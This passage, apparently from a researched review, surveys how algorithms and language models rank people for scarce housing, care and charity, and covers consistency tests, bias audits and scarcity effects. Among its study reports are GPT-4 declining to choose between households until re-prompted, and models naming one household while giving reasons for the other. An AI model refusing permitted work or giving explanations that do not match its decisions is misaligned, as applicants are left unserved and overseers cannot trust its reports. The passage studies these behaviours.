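The county had expected to lack enough data in about 5 per cent of cases, but Cheng and colleagues found that staff used the questionnaire for about 18 per cent of single adults after the AHA's launch. Staff also compute an AHA score for these people and use the higher of the two scores. The two scores were not correlated. This finding may not hold for other applicants, because staff use the questionnaire mainly when the records are poor.

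The questionnaire also seems to have helped the racial gap persist. Black and white people got places at similar rates when the AHA score decided their priority. But staff gave the questionnaire to 24.5 per cent of white people and 11.8 per cent of Black people, partly because white people tended to have sparser records. Among those who took it, 30 per cent of white people and 15.4 per cent of Black people got a place. Overall, 23.3 per cent of white people and 19.5 per cent of Black people got a place after the launch, a gap no smaller than before.

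Differences in eligibility, such as long-term homelessness, explain some of this, and the questionnaire group was small. The launch also coincided with the pandemic. The tool's lead developer co-wrote the study, which makes its unflattering main result more believable.

### The most vulnerable or the most helped

The AHA estimates how badly a person will fare without housing. Because it doesn't also estimate how they would fare with housing, which is needed to calculate expected benefit, it can rank someone whom a home would help a little above someone whom it would help a lot.

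If housing removes the risk entirely, the person at most risk also has the most to gain, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. The county relies on evidence that its programmes come close to removing the risk of homelessness. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* adds that a system reduces homelessness less if it favours people who would soon have left a shelter anyway. Both points support ranking by risk, at least for long-term supportive housing. They support it less when the help is only a few months of rent, and they don't show that a home prevents jail or psychiatric stays equally well for everyone.

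Caseworkers face this conflict daily. Before scores governed placements in St. Louis, caseworkers there sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it, according to earlier research described in *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about language models ranking homeless households. The paper also describes an experiment in which 458 online participants chose between pairs of households. Some consistently favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, while others favoured the one less likely to. Showing participants a predicted risk made the undecided more likely to favour the lower-risk household.

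If caseworkers can depart from a ranking only occasionally, they also have to decide when. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides. In each period two households compete for one place, and the rule gives it to the worse off. An override gives it to the other household, and gains

Δ = max(gain to the better-off household − gain to the worse-off household, 0).

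Let V(t, k) be the most total welfare she can expect with t periods left and k overrides in hand. She should override only when

Δ ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1),

because the right-hand side is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

Suppose she has two weeks left and one override. Half the time, the rule already picks the household that would gain more. Otherwise, an override gains 4 or 6 extra months of stable housing, with equal chances. Saving the override for next week is worth half of 5 months on average, or 2.5, so she should use it this week on either gain. If the possible gains are instead 1 and 9, saving it is still worth 2.5 months, but she should pass up a gain of 1 and wait for a possible 9. Measuring in days would multiply the gain from overriding now and the value of waiting by the same number, so her decisions wouldn't change. Pokharel, Das and Fowler prove that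 changing the scale of the gains has no effect on her decisions for any number of periods and overrides, under certain assumptions about how gains vary. How often she should override does depend on the shape of the distribution, and she should be patient if a few cases would bring enormous gains.

The researchers compared the model with St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers had no official ranking then, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement for each household and counted any other placement as an override. The odds of placing a household in a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 per cent lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. They were also higher in October, when the federal budget year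 starts, than in most later months.

This fits the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, but a lack of vacancies could be a simpler explanation. A caseworker can't place anyone in a full building, whatever she thinks of the household, and the tree had no data on which buildings were full. Households that waited all weekend may also have been in worse shape by Monday. The researchers treat the calendar patterns as descriptive. The records cannot show whether the overrides did any good, because nobody observed what the other placement would have achieved.

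In Allegheny County, staff have less room to depart from the ranking because strict eligibility rules limit how far they can move anyone on the waiting list. After controlling for eligibility, Cheng and colleagues found no clear relation between a person's chance of getting a place before the AHA's launch and her AHA score, which was calculated retrospectively. After the launch, each extra point raised the odds of getting a place by about a third.

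### What Los Angeles policymakers said

A model could instead try to estimate how much each programme would help a person, and match her to the one that would help most. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) showed one such system to 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles, where over 75,000 people were homeless in 2024. The system uses past outcomes to put each person in a queue for supportive housing, rapid rehousing or services alone. On historical data, it was predicted to help about 300 more people leave homelessness.

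Four of the 13 interviewees were more positive about AI matching after the interview, and none was less positive. One, who thought matching should be a human connection, opposed it throughout. The others generally wanted a person to keep the final decision, but hoped the software would save time for overworked staff and reduce favouritism. One recalled that when a politician telephoned about a client, staff had to house that client whatever the score.

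Their doubts were mostly practical. They called the city's data "horrible" and "really crappy", and some suspected that clients and case managers inflated VI-SPDAT answers to get clients housed. They also disagreed about fairness. Some preferred that racial groups receive supportive housing at equal rates, while others preferred that they leave homelessness at equal rates, and a policy can seldom achieve both. Several were unsure whether to tell people their place in the queue. One feared that people who learned of a ten-year wait would be less willing to deal with the government.

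The model also treated all supportive flats as the same. Someone who has spent years in jail may find a crowded shelter unbearable, and a 19-year-old is unlikely to want one flat for life. People can refuse an offer, so a match that ignores what they want may fail even if the prediction behind it is accurate.

The interviews are good evidence that these officials would consider such a tool, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would work or whether homeless people would accept it. Only two of the 13 interviewees had been homeless, and the interviewer, an AI specialist, did not always correct misunderstandings about the technology.

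### What applicants reveal by waiting

Public housing, which local authorities rent cheaply to people on low incomes, gives applicants more ways to express a preference. In some cities they choose which buildings to wait for. They can also refuse a flat or leave the waiting list.

*Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design* (2021), by the economist Daniel Waldinger, studies how applicants in Cambridge, Massachusetts, chose among housing developments with different waiting times. An applicant who chose a development with a long waiting list when one with a shorter list was open to her showed that she valued her choice enough to wait longer for it.

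The inference takes some care, because a choice also depends on where the person lives now. Suppose an estate has a one-year wait and a tower has a five-year wait. Carla sleeps in her car, and Dev has a friend's spare room. Both value the tower at $4,000 a year more than the estate. The invented figures below show what each home is worth to them compared with staying put, and then that value reduced by 10 per cent for each year of waiting.

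| | Estate, per year | Tower, per year | Estate, allowing for the wait | Tower, allowing for the wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | $20,000 | $24,000 | $18,000 | $14,200 | Estate |
| Dev | −$1,000 | $3,000 | −$900 | $1,800 | Tower |

Carla takes the estate because waiting would be too hard on her. A housing authority would be wrong to conclude that she prefers the estate, since she prefers the tower exactly as strongly as Dev does.

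Waldinger therefore jointly estimated how much applicants valued particular developments and how much they valued getting any public housing. He then simulated the rules that other American cities use. Some of these require an applicant to accept whatever flat comes up or lose her place.

He found that choice makes the housing worth more to the people who get it, because they end up in buildings that suit them. It also makes the housing less well targeted, because the tenants are on average less disadvantaged than they would be without choice. In the example, if the authority offers Dev only a flat on the estate, he refuses, and the flat goes to the next person on the list, who may be as desperate as Carla. If he can choose the tower, he stays on the list and eventually takes a flat that Carla would have valued far more.

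Removing choice thus selects needy people by making the offer less attractive, which leaves those who accept worse off. Suppose two women are living in their cars, one of whom works beside the tower while the other has a mother beside the estate. If each is offered the building that suits the other, she will accept it rather than lose her place. The authority could have housed both women better by swapping their flats. Where it can observe need, it can give priority to people like Carla and still let them choose. The case for removing choice is strongest when need is hard to observe and refusals are the best evidence available.

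Waldinger's estimates assume that applicants understand the waiting times and plan ahead. Someone who joins the shortest list because a clerk suggested it would look more desperate than she is. Leaving a list is even harder to interpret. Allegheny County drops people from its waiting list if staff can't reach them for an update every 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. The people dropped will include some who have found a home and some who have only lost their phone.

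## Language models as allocators

The allocators described so far work from rules that someone could write down, even if Allegheny County's would fill many pages. An agency that gives its files to a general-purpose language model has no such rule. Suppose a caseworker pastes in an interview with Denise, who has slept in her car for 14 months, and asks how urgently she needs a home. The model can consider that the car is about to be towed, which no question on the VI-SPDAT covers, but nobody decided beforehand how much that should count. It can also process her own description of what she wants.

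### Need inferred from case notes

*The Accuracy Trap* (2026) gives an example of need computed from free text. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to classify child welfare case notes from Toronto by whether they record progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score is the share of its notes that do not, so a family with 6 such notes out of 20 scores 0.3.

The score is simple to calculate, but it depends on what caseworkers choose to write. A family will look riskier if its caseworker records every missed phone call than if the caseworker writes mainly when something improves. Child welfare professionals checked the model's labels on 6,031 notes, which tested whether it classified the notes correctly but not whether the score measures risk.

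*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports less encouraging results on a similar task. The study, conducted with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help caseworkers trace themes through a case but could not correctly pick out the notes about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Those are probably the cases where an overworked caseworker would most like help.

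### Ten pairs of households

Ranking hundreds of people at once is unreliable, so researchers usually ask a model to choose between two people at a time. Pokharel and colleagues first did this with ten pairs of household profiles that Kube and colleagues (2022) had drawn from St. Louis records for their experiment with 458 lay people. Each profile lists details such as family size, income, disability and the services the household asked for. The model chooses which household gets transitional housing, which is long-term and includes a case manager, and the other gets emergency shelter.

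Eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, chose ten times for each pair under four conditions, for a total of 400 choices per model. The predictions in the table are about whether a household would need homeless services again within two years.

| What the model had | How the models chose |
|---|---|
| Household details | Most favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others |
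| Predictions only | Seven favoured lower-risk households, and GPT-3.5 favoured higher-risk ones |
| Household details, after making its own prediction | Much the same as with household details alone |
| Household details and ready-made predictions | Most moved towards the choices they had made from predictions alone |

When a model was given the same pair again, it usually made the same choice. Its choices were inconsistent across different pairs, as if it followed no fixed rule about whether to help the household in most danger or the one most likely to do well. Kube and colleagues had found the same in people. The main difference was that making a prediction first led about a third of the people to favour lower-risk households but had little effect on the models.

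Pokharel and colleagues call choosing the lower-risk household "outcome-oriented", but housing does not always help that household more. Suppose transitional housing cuts one household's chance of returning from 30 to 20 per cent and another's from 80 to 50. The first household has the lower risk with or without housing, but the second gains three times as much. A model that favours low risk would therefore do worse on expected benefit than a rule that served the household at highest risk.

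Resembling lay people is also a low standard for a housing office. GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the grounds that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it chose.

### Ranking 1,584 households

The second task was closer to what a housing office does. Pokharel and colleagues took the questionnaire answers of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people whom St. Louis had assessed between 2021 and 2024, and had models rank the cases within each group by comparing them in pairs. The single adults alone form 52,650 pairs, so the models compared a random 40 per cent of the pairs in each group.

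A method called Rank Centrality turned the choices into a ranking. It treats each choice as a link from the household that lost to the one that won. The more time a random walk along these links spends at a household, the higher that household ranks. A win therefore counts for more against a household that usually wins.

The answers were confidential, so the researchers used only Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which they could run on their own computers. Both models were small even then and are now old. Each model ranked every group twice. In the table, 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one reverses the other.

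| Group | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

A young person's place in DeepSeek's first ranking barely predicted her place in the second, even though her answers were the same. The rankings were just as weakly related to the city's other official tool, a medical frailty score, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.16.

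The researchers also found that the answers that most affected each ranking changed from run to run, and that the same answer sometimes had opposite effects. Sleeping in a car moved single adults slightly one way in Llama's first ranking and slightly the other way in its second. Unanswered questions also mattered, particularly for families and young people. Denise's refusal to discuss her drinking earns her no points on the VI-SPDAT, but in these rankings a refusal could move someone up or down, and she would have no way of knowing which.

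The models' disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is a weak criticism of them, because that tool predicts harm so poorly. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT predicted who received intensive housing help better than either model did, which is unsurprising because caseworkers were supposed to use its scores. The disagreement between a model's own two rankings is more serious, because when two rankings differ that much, at least one must be badly wrong.

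### Contradictions within a run and between runs

In June 2026, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, proposed that agencies run two tests before they trust such a ranking.

The first check detects contradictions within a single run. If a model judges Cal more vulnerable than Dot, Dot more vulnerable than Eli, and Eli more vulnerable than Cal, the three form a circular triad, and no ranking is consistent with all three judgements. In the invented example below, a model has compared every pair among five people.

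| Person | Judged more vulnerable than | Wins | Trios in which this person beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Bea, Cal, Dot, Eli | 4 | 6 |
| Bea | Cal, Dot, Eli | 3 | 3 |
| Cal | Dot | 1 | 0 |
| Dot | Eli | 1 | 0 |
| Eli | Cal | 1 | 0 |

Every trio that is not circular has exactly one member who beats the other two. Five people make ten trios, and the last column accounts for nine, so one is circular. The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, compares the number of circular triads, T, with the largest number possible:

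ζ = 1 − T / Tmax

Tmax is n(n² − 1)/24 when the number of people n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when it is even. With five people, Tmax is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

The coefficient is the same wherever the circle falls in the ranking. With two homes to give, the agency can house Amir and Bea and ignore the circle. With three, it has to choose arbitrarily among Cal, Dot and Eli for the last home. If the circle were among the top three, ζ would still be 0.8, but even the first home would go to someone chosen arbitrarily.

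For a long list, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of trios that are circular. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would make about a quarter of the trios circular and have a ζ of about zero.

The second test compares two complete runs. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means the rankings agree on 95 per cent of pairs.

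A model can pass either test and fail the other. If it put the households in a new random order at the start of each run and answered according to that order, its answers would be consistent within each run, but its rankings would differ between runs. If it gave the same circular answers in every run, its rankings would be identical even though the answers behind them contradicted each other.

The follow-up used the same St. Louis households and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. It tested three small models. These are the results for three of the four groups.

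| Model | Young people: ζ / τ | Families: ζ / τ | Emergency patients: ζ / τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.90 |

Llama's answers were the least self-contradictory in every group, including single adults. Pokharel and colleagues also rank Qwen first for agreement between runs in every group, but its lead is clear only for families. For young people and emergency patients, the lead is a few thousandths at most. With only two runs per model, a difference that small could be due to chance.

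Extra comparisons made the rankings more stable between runs but left the rate of circular triads about the same. An agency whose model has a low ζ should therefore change the model or the prompt before paying for more comparisons. It can measure ζ cheaply by having the model compare all 435 pairs among 30 households.

The most striking result is how much more consistent Llama became. Its repeat rankings of the same households correlated at 0.13 to 0.25 in 2025 and at about 0.9 in 2026, with the same share of pairs compared. The 2025 prompt asked which household should get transitional housing. The 2026 prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason, which the researchers found made the answers more consistent. They also kept the randomness of the output low. The earlier instability therefore can't have been a fixed property of the model, and an agency that tests one prompt learns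 little about how consistent the model will be with another.

The reasons created a new problem: the model sometimes named one household and then gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used a second model to infer the intended decision. An applicant who asked why she had been turned down could receive an explanation that supported her application instead of the decision.

### Consistent about what?

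A clerk who ranked households alphabetically would get the maximum score of 1 on both tests. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

The new prompt illustrates the danger because it defines the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years *if it receives help now*. Allegheny County instead predicts what will happen to people who do not get housing. Under the prompt's definition, a family that would need no more help after getting a flat ranks below one that would lose the flat within months. A model that followed the instruction correctly could therefore give homes to the households they would help least.

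Newer models make a related mistake when they write the formula themselves. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from past records. The code was meant to estimate how people would fare without help, but the records included people who had received help. Under suitable assumptions, one remedy is to train only on the records of people who received no help, as Allegheny County's analysts did.

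When given no hint about this, none of the six older models did so for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, did so in 23 per cent of their child welfare answers and 2 per cent of their healthcare answers. In 57 per cent of the child welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but left it in the code.

Some of those explanations made clear that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, which is a defensible reading of a vague request. When the prompt briefly described how the decisions affected the outcomes, the newer models nearly always wrote suitable code. The newest models can clearly solve this problem, but an agency has to know enough to raise it. An agency that asks for code also gets a formula that outsiders can inspect, which it would not get by asking the same model to rank people directly.

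### Sharing out work among simulated workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 larger models on a different kind of allocation. Each model assigns maths problems and factual questions to 12 workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. It starts with a public rating of each worker and receives results as they come in. The test has 63 sequences of 50 tasks, and a failed task can go to another worker.

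The benchmark treats each task as a chance to work, and so as a benefit to the worker who gets it. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when every worker gets the same number of tasks and close to 0 when one worker gets nearly all of them. Return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on their length. The score is equality multiplied by return, averaged over the sequences.

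| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: the worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
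| A worker picked at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 High were near the top of a popular chatbot ranking but came last here. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality. The models did share the work unevenly, but they were not very efficient either. The best return from any model was 69.5, little more than half that of the simple rule. GPT-5 High did worse than DeepSeek on both efficiency and equality, apparently because it relied more on the workers' initial ratings than on their results. Both simple rules outscored every model, and picking workers at random outscored 15 of the 20.

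The researchers then tried to persuade ten of the models to share more equally. Promising a reward or threatening a penalty in the prompt raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered returns by about 7 and 6 points respectively. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had weaker effects. Threats changed Claude Sonnet 4 the most, raising its equality by 0.23 and lowering its return by 18 points. Asking models for shorter answers made the sharing less equal. An official could thus change who gets what by adding a sentence to a prompt, and there would be no published cut-off for anyone to challenge.

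The benchmark is much weaker evidence about welfare, because its workers don't need anything. It counts giving everyone the same number of tasks as perfect equality, but housing offices and home care agencies serve people whose needs differ, as Jones's and Smith's did in the grapefruit problem.

### What newer models do with a hard-luck story

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a task closer to a charity's work. Lukk gave fourteen models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, varying the cause of the hardship and using names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated appeals one at a time, ranked them in groups and divided $10,000 among them.

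The cause of the hardship mattered most. People who blamed outside events, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused the problem, such as quitting a job. The second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Within this last group, those who mentioned a remedy such as treatment received $795 more than those who didn't.

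Surveys find that the public judges claimants similarly, and luck egalitarians would defend part of the pattern. But a tenant about to lose her home needs the rent whether she was laid off or fired for drinking, and nobody had told the models to consider blame. The pattern also rewards people who know what to write, because a model that works only from the appeal can't check whether someone has been sober for 30 days.

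Differences by race were smaller and depended on how the models were tested. When appeals were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally, and the average gap between white and other claimants was $36. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap was $121. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white ones when given one appeal at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when given several appeals together. An agency that tested its model in one format and used it in another could get the direction of the bias wrong.

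An agency can remove the penalty for drinking from a points system by deleting a question. With a language model, it can only add an instruction and test whether the instruction works. *AllotNet* instead uses a small model that weighs seven ethical criteria, and staff can see and change the weights. The model may queue cases for a person to review, but it may not reject anyone. Its developer has so far trained it only on an artificial population, so its readability is better established than the quality of its decisions.

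Language models can also be too uniform. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, choose between pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. About 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models' choices. The models also rarely took the option of tossing a coin. In St. Louis, small models gave erratic answers about long questionnaires, whereas these larger models gave nearly the same answer every time about three facts. If one model replaced a hundred caseworkers, the same contestable view about drinkers would apply to every applicant, with no second caseworker who might see the case differently.

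### A need and a request that conflict

None of these experiments tests what a model does when a person's computed need and stated want differ. The St. Louis profiles listed the services each household had requested, but Pokharel and colleagues did not analyse whether the requests affected the choices. Lukk's appeals combine the need and the request in one story and include no independent assessment to compare with it.

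Other tests include wants but leave out needs. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models divided goods among people according to how much each person valued them, and differed from human participants mainly in how they treated equal outcomes. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues deliberately excluded ideas of fairness based on need. They gave models a share of a pirate treasure and asked whether the share was acceptable. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched people's answers 61 per cent of the time, less often than a much smaller model.

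*HoosierHelp* (2026) is a benchmark for language-model agents that help people navigate social services, which is a different task from allocating scarce services. As of December 2026, no published test appears to give an allocating model both an assessed need and a conflicting request.

Such a test would be easy to build. A researcher could write a file for a woman whom a nurse has assessed as needing nine hours of care a week, and change only what she asks for. She could request nine hours, fifteen hours, six hours, or six hours and a lift to choir practice. If the fifteen-hour request brings a larger award, with no new evidence of need, the model is rewarding people for asking. If she asks for six hours and gets nine, it is overriding a request that would have freed three hours for someone else. The last version would test whether a request about the form of help changes the amount she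 gets. The researcher would need to repeat each version many times and in several wordings, because Llama's results varied so much between prompts.

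## How need models fail and how they are audited

When a researcher invents a case file, she decides how many hours of care the person in it needs, so she can check a model's result against that number. An agency's real files contain only what somebody recorded. An auditor could recalculate every score from those files and find no mistakes even if the formula counts the wrong things, so she needs evidence from outside the system to discover that problem.

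### Scores that measure the budget

A need score has the wrong target if it follows the money available, or the services people used before, more closely than need. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this. Suppose an agency gives everyone in a remote district ten hours of care a week because it can't hire more carers there. A model trained on past awards will predict ten hours for the next applicant from that district, and when she gets them, the prediction will count as correct even if she needs more.

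In a well-known example from American health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that picked patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But medical records showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients' costs understated their need. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

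Home care agencies seldom have such records, but they could send clinicians who don't know the scores to visit a random sample of applicants and record missed meals, falls and days without a wash. The sample has to include applicants who were turned down, because visits to existing clients can't show whom the formula missed. If applicants who were turned down went without help as often as those who were accepted, the formula would not be measuring need.

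An auditor can check a cut-off mostly from the agency's own papers. For each change, she notes the date, the reason officials gave and the figures available to them. If a cut-off rises a month after a budget vote, with no new evidence about need, it is a spending limit. An agency may have to set one, but it should then count excluded people as unserved rather than as not needing help. Upturn's work on Missouri and Nebraska shows how much auditors can learn about such changes from meeting minutes and draft rules.

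### The values a ranking implies

Even a score with a sensible target favours some people over others, and officials can't always say why. A programme may rank one household above another because that household is expected to gain more, or because the programme gives more weight to its welfare. The ranking looks the same either way, but *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a method for telling the two reasons apart.

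They write the value of helping household i as

valueᵢ = wᵢ × (a + b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + …).

Here wᵢ is the weight the programme gives the household, and each Δ is the effect of the help on one outcome, such as consumption or health. Each b is the value the programme puts on a unit of that outcome, and a is the value of giving the help regardless of its measured effects.

Suppose a transfer adds $30 a month to a village household's consumption and $20 to a town household's, and the programme values nothing else. If the programme ranks the two households equally, the village household's weight times 30 must equal the town household's weight times 20, so the village household has two thirds of the town household's weight. A programme could also rank the village household first and still give it less weight.

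With real data, the researchers first estimate how much each type of household gains, preferably using a randomised trial. They then find the weights and values that make the observed ranking most likely. This works only if some characteristics affect how much a household gains but are not themselves a reason for the programme to favour it. An auditor has to use judgement to choose those characteristics.

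Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying poor families about $20 a month in 1997. The government had phased it in at random across 506 villages, so the researchers could estimate its effects. They assumed that the programme had no reason to favour a household for details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. The poverty score gave indigenous households about 1.8 times the priority of otherwise similar households. But indigenous households also gained much more from the money, and once the researchers allowed for that, the ranking implied a weight about a sixth lower for them than for others. Poorer, larger and less educated households still received extra weight.

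To compare these implied values with what people said they wanted, the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The typical respondent gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others. A revised poverty score from 2003 had already moved the implied weight in that direction. The method can also be used to derive a ranking from a given set of values. If school attendance had been PROGRESA's only goal, richer households would have ranked first, which few supporters of an anti-poverty programme would expect.

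The result for indigenous households is sensitive to how an extra peso is valued. In their main analysis, the researchers counted it as worth more to a household that consumes less. When they counted every peso equally, the implied weight for indigenous households became positive, though it was still much smaller than the ranking alone suggested. The safer conclusion is that much of the priority for indigenous households matched their larger gains. The method also can't show what officials intended, since they may have been wrong about who would gain. Most agencies have no trial from which to estimate the gains.

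### Errors near the cut-off

A score can measure the right thing and still rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a programme has a cut-off of 18 points and its scores are typically off by 2 points in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, someone who ought to score 19 will fall below the cut-off about 31 per cent of the time, while someone who ought to score 24 almost never will.

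An agency can therefore learn most about these mistakes by reassessing people within a few points of the line. A second assessor should visit a random sample from both sides without seeing the first result. Repeat runs and the coefficient of consistency provide a similar check on a language model. None of these checks will detect a mistake that both assessments share, such as one caused by a question that one group tends to misunderstand, so the auditor also has to compare groups.

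### Gaps that widen as places run out

Those comparisons are harder to interpret when help is scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analysed two rules that treat everyone within a category alike.

Under a strict ranking, the agency serves the top category first and moves down until the places run out. If there are B places, m people in higher categories and n people in the category where places run out, each person in that category has a chance of

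(B − m) / n.

Everyone above gets a place, and nobody below does. Under fixed shares, the agency reserves a proportion w of the places for each category, so a person's chance is

wB / n, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them in an urgent category and 800 in a standard one. Group A has 100 people in each category, and Group B has 100 urgent applicants and 700 standard ones. The table compares a strict ranking with a rule that reserves 40 per cent of places for urgent cases. Under the second rule, if everyone in a category has a place, any places left in that category stay empty.

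| Places | Strict ranking: A / B | Ratio | Gap in percentage points | Fixed shares: A / B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75% / 56% | 1.3 | 19 | 73% / 52% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 50% / 12.5% | 4.0 | 37.5 | 27.5% / 18% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 12.5% / 3.1% | 4.0 | 9.4 | 6.9% / 4.5% | 1.5 |

Under the strict ranking, members of A are 1.3 times as likely as members of B to get a place when there are 600 places, and four times as likely when there are 200. The scores are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the number of places. When that number falls to 50, the ratio stays at four, but the gap in percentage points shrinks by three quarters. An official who reports only the percentage-point gap could therefore claim that the service had become more equal, even though far fewer people got a place and the ratio had not changed.

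Moon and Guha write that the ratio can become arbitrarily large, which happens if one group is almost absent from the top category. In the example, both groups have members there, so the ratio levels off. Fixed shares keep the ratio low, but then only 20 of the 50 places go to urgent cases.

The researchers also used shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024. They assumed that the city put families ahead of single adults and had housing for 5 per cent of the shelter population. Refugee claimants were more likely to be in families, so about 5.5 per cent of them would get a home, compared with 4.4 per cent of other people. That difference of about one percentage point would give refugee claimants a 26 per cent better chance of getting a home. Reserving 70 per cent of homes for families and 30 per cent for single adults would cut that advantage to 13 per cent.

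*The Accuracy Trap* extends the argument to individual scores. It models a score as

score = ρ × true risk + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect ranking. If two groups' average risks differ by Δ, the ratio of their chances of selection, D, grows roughly as

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ).

The cut-off t rises as places become scarcer. Because t is multiplied by ρ, a more accurate model widens the ratio most when places are scarcest.

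Here are the ratios for two groups of equal size whose average risks differ by half a standard deviation. The higher-risk group comes first.

| Share of people served | Weak model (ρ = 0.4) | Ratio | Strong model (ρ = 0.8) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.8% / 17.2% | 1.3 | 25.5% / 14.5% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 6.0% / 4.0% | 1.5 | 7.0% / 3.0% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1.3% / 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.5% / 0.5% | 3.0 |

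The paper calls the weak model's noise an accidental buffer for the group with lower scores. The mathematics is right, but the word "trap" assumes that a larger ratio is worse. In the model, the first group is at higher risk, and the strong model reaches more of the people at greatest risk. In the paper's data on breast cancer in the United States, with places for 5 per cent of patients, the model would select 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients, because it predicts that Black patients are more likely to die within five years. Few people would want to add noise to that ranking to bring the rates closer together.

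With the same scarcity, 9.1 per cent of inner-city families would get priority under the Toronto child welfare scores, compared with 3.2 per cent of outer-city families. Since the scores depend on what caseworkers write, some of the gap could come from differences in how inner-city and outer-city teams keep notes.

The researchers tested the effect of accuracy by adding noise to existing scores, and the gaps narrowed. But a real improvement to a model does not necessarily widen them, because it may correct errors that fall mostly on one group. In Allegheny County, for instance, Black and white applicants received places at similar rates when the more accurate tool's score decided their priority.

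*The Accuracy Trap* recommends that agencies report the ratio between groups at several levels of supply and accuracy, so that they can see the effect of a budget cut in advance. This test is useful, but auditors should also compare how often people from each group get places when independent assessors judge them to be in equal need. If the gap disappears in this comparison, it reflects a difference in need, but if it remains, the score is treating similar people differently. The paper also suggests placing people with similar scores in a band and drawing lots within it, which makes sense when the differences within the band are no larger than the score's usual error.

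### More places or a better model

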